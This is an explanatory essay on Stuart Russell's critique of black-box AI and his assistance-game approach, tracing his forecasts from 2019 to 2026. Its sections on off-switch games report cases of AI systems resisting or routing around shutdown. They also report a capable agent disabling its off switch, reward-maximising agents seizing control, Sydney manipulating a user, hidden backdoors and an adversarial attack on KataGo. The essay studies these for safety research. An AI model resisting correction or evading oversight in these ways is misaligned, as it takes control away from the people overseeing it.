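# Stuart Russell's case against building general AI as a black box

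## What Russell said general AI still lacked

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent critic of the way companies now build artificial intelligence. He and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Over 1,300 universities in 118 countries use the textbook, according to the author's note in *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

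Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective, such as checkmate or a destination on a map, and the machine finds a way to reach it. Early AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from philosophy and economics, and considered a machine intelligent to the extent that they could expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell thinks this approach fails for very capable machines because nobody can write down everything people care about. He wants machines that stay uncertain about what people want.

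He also objects to how engineers now build these systems. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, that for most of its history AI had resembled aeronautics or electronics. Researchers broke intelligence into parts, worked out the mathematics of each part, and put the parts together. They could usually predict whether a design change would help. In end-to-end training, nobody designs the parts. Engineers take one large neural network, in effect a circuit with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and adjust the numbers until the circuit performs well on a vast body of data. Large language models (LLMs), which developers first train to predict text, are the leading example. Russell calls such systems black boxes because inspecting their parameters brings almost no understanding, even though anyone with access can see every one.

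Russell does not object to neural networks as components. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, searches a tree of possible moves much as older game programs did. It uses neural networks to pick branches and judge positions.

Russell makes three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that scaling up trained networks will not by itself produce general-purpose AI (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. The second is that nobody can show such networks to be safe, and the third is that people can build an alternative they understand. Russell made the first claim before ChatGPT was released, and events have tested it more severely than the other two.

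### Four missing pieces in 2019

In chapter 3 of *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell dismissed the charts that extrapolate computing power until it overtakes the brain. Faster machines, he wrote, "just give you the wrong answer more quickly." To work out what was missing, he imagined the leading experts combining all their best ideas with unlimited resources, and asked how the resulting system would still break in the real world. He identified four missing things and thought there might be more, "but not very many more."

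One missing ability was understanding language. Most of what a person knows comes from other people's words, so a machine that understood what it read could skip thousands of years of learning. But it would need knowledge to read, and would have to get much of that knowledge by reading. Russell's example was a fourth-grade test question about whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skate race. A reader has to know that people wear the skates and that the surface is under them. Attempts to start a machine on easy text had gone badly. NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University program that read the web from 2010 to 2018, collected over 120 million beliefs but assigned confidence to only 3 percent of them. Human experts had to remove errors such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States. Russell suspected that no single breakthrough would fix this,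 but he expected hand-coded knowledge and richer ways of representing facts to help.

The next gap was cumulative learning, which Russell illustrated with an example he has returned to since. In September 2015 the LIGO observatory, with detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, registered gravitational waves from two black holes that had merged about 1.4 billion years earlier. The physicists could recognise the signal because they had calculated its exact shape from general relativity. That calculation relied on concepts accumulated over centuries, including mass, force, fields and lasers. In principle one could treat the whole history as a single mapping from everything humans ever sensed to a hypothesis about what appeared on LIGO's screens. Russell described that view as "data in, hypothesis out, black box in between" and said "it cannot be done."

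Russell argued that learners need prior knowledge to decide what is relevant and to form new concepts. A baseball game, for example, is relevant to predicting traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge but not to predicting gravitational waves. A program that watches backgammon can state the rules far more briefly once it has defined "doubles." Researchers knew how to get machines to do this only in simple cases. Russell acknowledged that the tools he preferred, probabilistic programs, can build in prior knowledge but also lacked effective methods for generating new concepts. He was intrigued that deep networks found useful intermediate features, such as eyes and stripes, with very simple learning algorithms.

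Russell thought the most important step was discovering high-level actions. In *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, a getAbstract interview about the book, he described the missing ability as planning over long time scales. AlphaGo can look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor-control decisions.

A planner with *b* options at each of *d* steps faces *b*<sup>*d*</sup> possible sequences. At 60 steps there are far too many to enumerate, so AlphaGo explores only the promising branches. That approach is hopeless at ten million steps. People manage because they plan at many levels. If every step in a plan expands into a dozen smaller ones, seven levels cover 12<sup>7</sup>, or about 36 million, elementary movements. The planner never has to consider more than a dozen steps at a time, and distant steps can stay vague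 until they come close.

Russell explained more precisely in the book that existing algorithms could already plan with a hierarchy of actions if people supplied it, but nobody knew how a machine could build one. Humans inherit theirs through language and culture. Buying a plane ticket, for example, is a single step now, but in 1910 it would have meant research, letters and negotiations with aeronautical pioneers. When a robot learns to stand up because its trainer rewards it for raising its head, the trainer already has the idea of standing up. Russell wanted the robot to discover for itself that being able to stand up is useful. He thought this advance "could occur any moment," perhaps from existing ideas combined in the right way.

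The remaining gap was in how a machine manages its own thinking. AlphaGo performs millions or billions of units of computation per move, all of the same kind, so its designers could find a reasonable scheme for choosing among them. Its opponent Lee Sedol probably performed no more than a few thousand, but of many kinds, including dividing the board into regions, setting goals such as keeping a group alive, and ruling out whole classes of moves. Researchers did not know how to organise such a mixture to reach good decisions quickly.

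### A forecast in 2022, a shorter list in 2023

In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell (2022) predicted that within ten years researchers would probably stop relying on end-to-end training and return to modular systems whose parts have defined meanings and are based on logic and probability theory. Deep learning would remain crucial for connecting those systems to raw perceptual data, as he said it was in Waymo's self-driving cars. He admitted that this view was far from universally shared.

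Some of his reasons concerned the performance of deep networks, which often failed to generalise robustly and needed far more examples than a person does. He thought such problems might cause flagship projects like self-driving cars to fail. Others concerned knowledge. Engineers can analyse a modular system in terms of what it knows and how it reasons from that, and they can improve it by giving it a fact instead of collecting more training data. Prior knowledge also lets a learner generalise from few examples. He added that the parts need not be hand-made, since science is a modular body of knowledge that people learned from data.

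He also argued that circuits are poorly suited to representing general knowledge. For example, a short program with a loop can add numbers of any length. A circuit of fixed size has no loop, so it needs separate components for every length it handles. A circuit trained on examples may approximate addition well where examples were plentiful and fail elsewhere.

ChatGPT appeared later that year. When Russell testified in July 2023, he listed three missing pieces: a design guaranteed to give a system a coherent internal model of the world, whereas an LLM might only predict text; a kind of learning in which discoveries really build on one another; and a way to plan and direct a system's activity over long periods. The world model had replaced language itself on his list. To support the need for one, he cited a colleague's report that ChatGPT had said first that an elephant is bigger than a cat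 and then that neither is bigger than the other. He had also merged the items on planning and on managing thought.

He also described defects specific to LLMs. They had no memory beyond the context window, the text a model can take in at once. They could not deliberate at length because they passed the input through a fixed number of circuit layers before producing output. They still got multi-digit addition wrong, despite millions of examples and hundreds of complete explanations in the training data. He returned to the example of LIGO, saying that nobody had even the beginning of an idea of how an LLM could do something similar.

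Russell concluded that LLMs were "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle," though one of unknown shape, and that further scaling was "unlikely by itself" to complete the puzzle. He predicted that progress would need new ideas, but he did not tell the senators that those ideas would be slow to arrive or that AGI was far off. He pointed to projects already working around the weaknesses of LLMs, including Google's plan to merge them with reinforcement learning (training by reward). He also retold the story of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction.

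### The 2025 survey

Many of Russell's colleagues shared the doubt about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and also surveyed 475 people. Of those who answered the question, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a finding about LLMs, but the question covered current AI approaches in general. The 76 percent may also describe fewer than 475 people, because respondents to the survey in the panel's report, AAAI (2025), chose which themes to answer, and only 31 percent chose the one on AI with physical bodies. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical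 about language models achieving AGI*, the panel listed weaknesses similar to those Russell named, in long-term planning, continual learning, and the structured memory for past events that humans have.

Russell helped organise the report and co-chaired its chapter on ethics and safety. His comments to the press went further than his testimony had. He told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4, and he blamed the use of circuits. He said a circuit has to be enormous to represent a concept even approximately, "essentially as a glorified lookup table," and that the result has gaps. As evidence, he cited ordinary players who can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. He also told *New Scientist*, in a remark carried by the news site Futurism, that about a year earlier it had become obvious that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional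 sense had plateaued." He still held this view in early 2026, when he was quoted in *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* as saying that he had "never really bought into this scaling argument" and that the industry was "stuck in a paradigm" of training circuits.

This is a bolder position than the one he gave the Senate, that scale needs help from other ideas. LLMs could still form the core of a future AGI under that earlier view, but his claim that the field is stuck because it trains circuits suggests that they are the wrong core.

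### How the list looks in December 2026

Russell's claims about defects in his 2023 testimony have held up worst. Developers now train reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out their working at length before they answer. Each word the model writes goes back in as input, so the total step-by-step computation can grow with the length of the working, even though the number of layers per word stays fixed. This gets around the obstacle to deliberation without removing it. Memory has a similar workaround, since an agent (a model that acts through software tools) can keep notes in files and search them later. For addition, a model can write out the carries or run a short program.

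Of the items Russell listed in 2019, language has advanced the most. Current chatbots easily answer the roller-skate question, but they got there in a way Russell did not expect. He wanted to give systems hand-coded facts to start from. Most of the progress came instead from text prediction at enormous scale, which counts against him.

Long-range planning has advanced too. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires breaking a goal into parts, carrying them out, testing the result and revising. It is less clear that anyone has solved the problem Russell thought most important, which is how a system can invent new high-level actions. LLMs learn a huge number of high-level actions from human text, such as "write a test" and "refactor the module", much as Russell said people learn theirs from language and culture. These are enough for many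 purposes, but completing a day's programming is little evidence that LLMs can invent useful actions that humans have no name for. A day is also short compared with Russell's other example, a PhD, which he estimated at a trillion elementary actions.

Mathematics is good evidence against the view that LLMs only blend what they have read, a possibility Russell raised in 2023. As early as July 2025, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six. The problems were new and each required a full written proof, so the models could not simply retrieve an answer.

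This meets the LIGO challenge only in small part. The proofs draw on generations of other people's concepts, which is one side of what Russell meant by cumulative discovery. But the contest's organisers had already set the problems and knew that each had a solution, whereas the builders of LIGO had to decide what was worth measuring, construct the instrument, and find out by observation whether they were right. Another requirement is that a model keep what it learns, and Russell's own account makes this a little easier to meet. He stressed that later scientists never had access to the experiences of earlier ones, only to what they wrote down. A laboratory that trains its next model on the last model's published proofs has a cumulative process of roughly this kind, though people still run much of it.

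Whether models can now manage their own thinking is harder to judge. A reasoning model can detect a mistake in its written working and switch to another approach, whereas AlphaGo relied on a single kind of computation. But Russell's problem was how to choose which thoughts are worth having, so as to reach a good decision quickly. A model that thinks for longer may reach a better answer without choosing its thoughts any better, so a correct answer alone does not show that it directed its thinking well.

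The remaining item is the consistent world model. Russell asked for a design that *necessarily* produces one, so no capability result can show that this requirement has been met. A trained network might answer every question about elephants and cats correctly without any guarantee that its design produces a consistent model. Worded this way, the requirement concerns what people can guarantee about machines rather than what machines can do, so it belongs with his claim about safety more than with his forecast about scaling.

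### Scale or ideas?

How these gains affect Russell's forecast depends on what produced them. One explanation credits new ideas: reinforcement learning on reasoning, tools, and memory. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, partly shares Russell's view. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026 on. He predicts that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what the models can do. If new ideas were responsible for the gains, Russell's statement to the Senate still holds, because scale alone did not produce them.

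Russell's claim survives only in a weaker form, though. He had asked for conceptual breakthroughs and said that the core ideas for them came largely from outside deep learning. The advances that followed were mostly additions to the same trained circuits, and reinforcement learning was hardly new. In his own testimony, Russell traces it to a draughts program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956.

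The other answer is that much of this is still scaling. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and letting a model think for longer both take a great deal of computing power. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how hard it was, early on, to tell how much of the improvement in reasoning models came from better reasoning and how much from longer thinking time. The distinction mattered because longer thinking requires extra computing power for every question. To the extent that computing power produced the improvement, Russell underestimated scaling, and his talk of a plateau holds only in the narrow "conventional sense" he gave it.

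The gains probably came from both, and it is hard to separate their effects. The narrow claim of 2023 still stands, if only because the leading systems combine scale with other ideas and so do not test scale alone. The broader diagnosis of 2025 and 2026, that the field is stuck because it trains circuits, looks much weaker, because a stuck field should not have gone on to produce agents that can finish a day's programming.

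Russell's 2022 forecast has until about 2032 to come true. He expected logic and probability to be at the center of AI systems, with deep learning at the edge to handle raw perception. So far the field has built nearly the opposite. In today's agents, a trained network is at the center and calls logical tools such as proof checkers. This arrangement can make an individual result trustworthy, but it doesn't explain the network that found it.

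## Assistance games: machines that are unsure what people want

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. Russell uses the story to show how a machine built under the standard model can destroy things that people forgot to mention. In a more ordinary example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. An owner who notices can change the reward, but Russell worries about machines capable enough to prevent that.

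By October 2026, OpenAI had decided not to release a model it planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns that the model's goals did not match human interests. Russell told The Information that month that perfectly aligned machines, which know exactly what people want, are an unattainable goal, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He also regretted starting to use the term "alignment" in 2014.

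Russell's alternative to the standard model rests on three principles from *Human Compatible*, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior, which for Russell includes commands, requests, inaction, and the objects and institutions people have made.

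The second principle is unusual. Since the 1980s AI researchers have built machines that are uncertain about the state of the world, but they have nearly always left the objective fixed. Their technical excuse was that if a machine can never learn more about its objective, it may as well maximise the average of the possibilities, so the uncertainty makes no difference. But the uncertainty does matter once the machine can gather evidence about what people want.

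### A game with a hidden objective

Russell's group had worked out the mathematics before the book appeared. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what Russell now calls an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these ingredients:

- a set of states *s* of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions
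- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; *θ*), which both players receive at every step
- a probability distribution *P*<sub>0</sub>, from which the game draws the starting state and *θ*
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The parameter *θ* stands for what the person wants. Only she can see it, though she and the robot both know *P*<sub>0</sub>. Since they share one reward, the robot can score well only by doing what is good for a person with that *θ*.

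The robot starts with *P*<sub>0</sub> as its belief about *θ* and updates it by Bayes' rule. Whenever the person acts, the values of *θ* that made her action likely gain probability and the others lose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal robot needs to remember only this belief and the current state.

The older method of inverse reinforcement learning also infers a person's goals from behavior, but it treats her as acting alone. A person who makes coffee efficiently teaches a robot poorly, because a good teacher would slow down and show it where the spare beans are. In an assistance game the person has a reason to teach, because she benefits from what the robot learns.

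A small example in the paper shows how this works. A person values each paperclip at *θ* and each staple at 1 − *θ*, and the robot initially considers every *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects her to ignore it learns only that *θ* is below one half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92.

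Ordinary behavior can also leave a robot unsure what a person wants. A person who wants tea and a person who wants coffee will both fill the kettle, so watching someone fill it does not show which drink she wants, however rational she is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that if an action is optimal under two goals, a robot that assumes ordinary goal-directed behavior cannot become certain of the true goal from seeing that action. In the paper's remedy, the person chooses an action that indicates her goal, and the robot expects her to do so.

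### The off switch

A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

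Suppose the robot believes that the action's value to the person is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Acting at once is worth the average, 10. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when its value is positive. That happens 60 percent of the time, with an average value of 30, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Waiting is worth 8 more than acting at once because the person's veto prevents a 40 percent chance of an average loss of 20.

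The paper's first theorem generalizes this. If the person chooses rationally, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot already certain of the action's value gains nothing, because it can predict her decision.

People make mistakes, though. Let her choose wrongly with probability *p*. Good actions now go ahead with probability 1 − *p* and bad ones with probability *p*, so waiting is worth

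18(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 18 − 26*p*.

This falls below 10 once *p* exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31, and above that the robot does better to act without asking. The threshold depends on how unsure the robot is. If it believed the value lay between 5 and 15, acting would still be worth 10, but waiting would be worth 10(1 − *p*), so any chance of error would make acting the better choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high, and found the same trade-off. They did not think a robot should always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Designers also cannot fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that underrates what it knows becomes useless. In their calculations, the robot produced the most value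 when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Other changes to the rules also weaken the result. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each player sees only part of the situation. A perfectly rational person may then veto a good action because she lacks a fact that the robot has, which affects the robot's calculation much as a mistake would. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down. The optimal robot instead sits idle and proposes the other action in the next round, because shutting down would forfeit 99 chances to be useful. Letting the person also answer "wait" fixes this case. But if the game also penalizes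 taking up her attention, an optimal robot will sometimes act without asking, which most people would prefer to a household robot that asks permission to pick up each mug.

### When the robot's model is wrong

All of these robots know the correct form of the reward and lack only the value of *θ*. Carey (2017) dropped that assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52*θ*. Since *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52*θ*.

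The faulty robot is still uncertain about *θ*. But under its formula the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than the safe action or shutting down, so nothing a person tells it about *θ* can change its choice. In 5 percent of games the error coincides with *θ* = 1 and causes a loss of 50. This makes the average loss 2.5 per game, more than the best possible outcome could gain.

Carey then hard-wired the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person could then stop the faulty robots, and the game became worth 0.9 to her. When Carey added a route around the place where the person could give the order, the faulty robot took that route. Carey concluded that safety should depend on something small, such as one verified module, rather than on an entire prior and reward model being correct.

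Gleave replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that the framework's inventors never claimed to have covered this case. Both points are fair. But the theorem applies only when the robot's model is right, and people want an off switch for the times when something else has gone wrong.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a related objection, the problem of "fully updated deference." The blogger Scott Alexander explains it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) and relays an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

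The robot benefits from deferring because the person knows something it does not. A capable robot might get the same knowledge another way, by refusing to be switched off, studying people until it has learned all it can, and then acting. With the numbers above, a robot that could discover the action's true value for itself would also expect 18, since it would act only when the value was positive, while deferring to a person who errs a tenth of the time is worth 15.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed as an important limitation that the person's decision was the robot's only source of information, and wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

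This does no harm if the robot learns the right thing, but Alexander gives the example of an AI that learns the wrong kind of thing. It considers only goals of the form "fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color." Once people tell it that their favorite color is red, it no longer needs them.

Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers gave zero probability to everything people really want. With a broad prior, the machine would keep converging on what people want and act cautiously in the meantime. It would have to ask permission to keep observing unless it were certain that observing was harmless, and it would not be certain if it were using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. If its final objective were 0.1 percent off, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve on their own.

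Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule anyone can write down today to end up far from human values.

Alexander thinks the disagreement depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. That seems right, and it means fully updated deference is dangerous mainly in the situation Carey described. Russell's 0.1 percent doesn't settle the disagreement, because he measures the error by how much benefit people lose. A small error in describing what people want can make them lose nearly everything, as it did for Midas, who left out only a few items. If perfect alignment is unattainable, as Russell now says, every such machine will finish with some error, and the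 off-switch theorem doesn't limit how much harm that error does.

### People without a tidy objective

Russell gave his own list of unsolved problems in 2022. One is that people do not reliably act on their preferences. A machine that watches someone lose at chess and assumes she is rational must conclude that she wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, the machine needs a model of how people think, including the multi-level plans they are carrying out.

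Preferences also change. It is unclear whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person she will be in 2035, and a machine that can influence her might gradually shift her preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. A machine that serves many people must weigh their interests against one another, including the wishes of those who want others to suffer and of those who care mostly about having more than their neighbors. Russell points out that researchers have extended the game to irrational people, people who do not know their own preferences, and groups. These extensions make the problems precise, but Russell still considers the problems open.

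Some critics doubt that people have a utility function for the robot to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than rival methods, but objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. Alexander had spent the day writing and rewriting his post while cursing at the keyboard, and asked whether that was his revealed preference. Somebody has to choose the rules for inferring preferences from behavior, and any mistake in those rules will affect what the machine learns.

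Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is progress over guessing the answer. The comparison supports learning preferences over listing them by hand, which Yudkowsky conceded. It is weaker support for proving correctness, because everyone agrees on what a square root is. One response is to include more in the hidden part of the game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the robot uncertain about both a person's tastes and how imperfectly she reasons. Its title also lists incomplete preferences as a requirement, meaning preferences that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

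### Building an assistant

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because a robot that plans under uncertainty has to consider how each action might change its beliefs as well as the world. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the person already knows her own preferences (*θ*) to cut the complexity by an exponential factor. Their method also dropped the assumption that she is rational. Even so, earlier studies involved fewer than 20 possible goals.

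In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, built a version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps a player build a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and the game has more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

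The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that directly adjusts a network to earn more reward. The resulting assistant built essentially none of the house. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of several modified versions built about 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing actions. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each cell, and another predicts the player's next action. A tree search like AlphaGo's then uses these predictions to plan. With the same simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158.

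An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated player may fail with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and tested eight models of their behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built much too fast, while pure imitations of the recordings built too slowly. The best of the eight combined imitation with planning.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways modeled on how companies train LLMs. One learned to predict a builder's actions, much as an LLM learns to predict text. The other had further training to imitate an expert human assistant. Each built less than 3 percent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26 percent. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. The players were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero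 removed others like them.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work well beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence that they beat the methods companies use. The imitator had recordings of the expert from only nine sessions, while AssistanceZero could practice in simulation. In full reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training favors the kind they prefer. The team did not test this because it is hard to say whether a single step left or right was helpful. They have sketched how an LLM might play the game. A second LLM would act as the user and a third would judge whether the user's hidden task got done, so the reward would be only as accurate as the third LLM's judgments.

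### What a trained network inherits

The theorems describe an optimal player that starts from a suitable prior, updates it correctly and always picks the action with the highest expected value. AssistanceZero is a neural network trained to score well on a collection of houses. Training pushes its behavior toward that of an optimal player in situations like those it practiced on, but no theorem establishes how close it gets or what it does elsewhere. Once trained, it doesn't need the search. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the assistant built 27.3 percent of the house with the search off and 27.0 percent with it on. Without the search, the assistant does not explicitly weigh what the player it is helping might want before each move.

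Two networks could both stop when a player removes a block and earn identical scores in training. One might stop because it tracks its uncertainty about the player's goal, and the other because pausing after removals scored well in Minecraft. Only the first would have a reason to defer to a person in an unfamiliar setting. Small changes to training can also remove that reason. In one of their PPO experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

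More recent theory has not yet closed the gap between work that has proofs and work that has scale. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly while the person's preferences may change from round to round. It measures how far their joint results fall short, but it assumes finite lists of preferences and actions.

Alexander had raised this problem in 2022, writing that modern training offers no natural place to insert uncertainty about goals. Russell answered that this was true only of deep learning systems. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is still a search program, and future systems might combine trained networks with programmable parts. His answer makes the safety case for assistance games depend on his case against black boxes, because the guarantees apply to a machine whose beliefs and objective are explicit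 enough to check, and end-to-end training does not produce such a machine.

Russell has not presented the method as ready for use. In 2022 he wrote that researchers still had to agree on design templates for provably beneficial AI, meaning AI that can be proved to leave people better off under stated assumptions, before regulators could have concrete guidance. A year later he told the Senate of "our current lack of understanding of how to control AGI systems." He also warned that LLMs may be forming objectives of their own as they imitate human writing, and that "we have no way to find out what they are."

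## The 2023–2024 case against systems nobody understands

Russell's warning that LLMs may have objectives nobody can discover is part of a longer argument he made in testimony, talks and papers through 2023 and 2024. The argument starts with how LLMs learn and ends with what the law should require of the companies that build them. In May 2023 he told CNN (2023) that nobody can tell whether LLMs are safe, because nobody knows whether they reason or what goals they may have learned.

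### Imitating people who want things

Russell told the Senate that training an LLM is a case of imitation learning, in which one system learns to copy another's behavior. Each word a person writes is a small decision, and the model learns to make similar decisions. People write to achieve goals, such as winning an argument, keeping a job, getting elected or persuading someone to marry them. A model trained on text in many languages acquires a separate mode for each language, even when the data mixes them together. Russell expects it to acquire goals in the same way, as modes that something in a conversation can switch on. These goals need not be consistent, so a model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

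Russell's main example is a February 2023 conversation between Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* and "Sydney," an early form of GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney declared its love for Roose and told him, for pages, that he did not love his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but Sydney kept returning to romance. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts and then wiping the model's memory of them. *Safe AI*, a set of Russell's slides from 2023, shows another reply in which Sydney lists things its "shadow self" might enjoy, including hacking into websites and manipulating users into doing illegal things.

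The slides divide the goals a model might pick up into two kinds. An indexical goal refers to whoever holds it. A person who wants to drink coffee wants to drink it herself, so a machine that copied her goal would want the coffee for itself and would have no reason to fetch hers. A common goal, such as painting the wall, is one that a person and a machine can share, since it doesn't matter who does the painting. Russell considers indexical goals obviously very bad in a machine, and common goals potentially very bad too, because of the Midas problem. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) gives the example of a machine that prevents climate change by eliminating the people who cause it.

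Sydney is vivid but fairly weak evidence for this, because a model that was only predicting the next lines of a story about a lovesick chatbot would have written much the same text. We can't tell from a transcript whether the model had a goal or was only continuing a story, and that matters for whether the goal would carry over to other settings.

Part of the premise is also out of date. In the 2024 talk Russell contrasted LLMs, which imitate, with systems that optimize a fixed objective, but developers now train LLMs heavily by reward as well. A model might therefore get some goals from human text and others from whatever its training happened to reward. Russell, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues had already examined the second possibility in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They argued that a sufficiently capable agent trained to maximize reward over long periods would have an incentive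 to take control of the reward and to stop people from interfering.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Russell also doubts that strong test results are as meaningful as they seem. An attacker can make an image classifier give a photograph any label by altering a few pixels in a way people can't see. A contractor who trains a network can hide a backdoor that the customer cannot detect, then use specially designed inputs to produce any output the contractor wants.

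Unlike those attacks, which need doctored inputs or a dishonest supplier, the Go attack that Russell likes to cite needs only legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues attacked KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

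The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, though amateurs beat the adversary easily. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Extra search helped only partly. With ten million search steps per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

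People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without help from a computer. In the game on Russell's slides, the bot is rated about 5200, the human champion about 3800 and Pelrine about 2300. The bot also receives a nine-stone handicap, a head start an expert would give a novice. Russell told the Senate that an "average human player" could do this, which somewhat understates Pelrine's skill.

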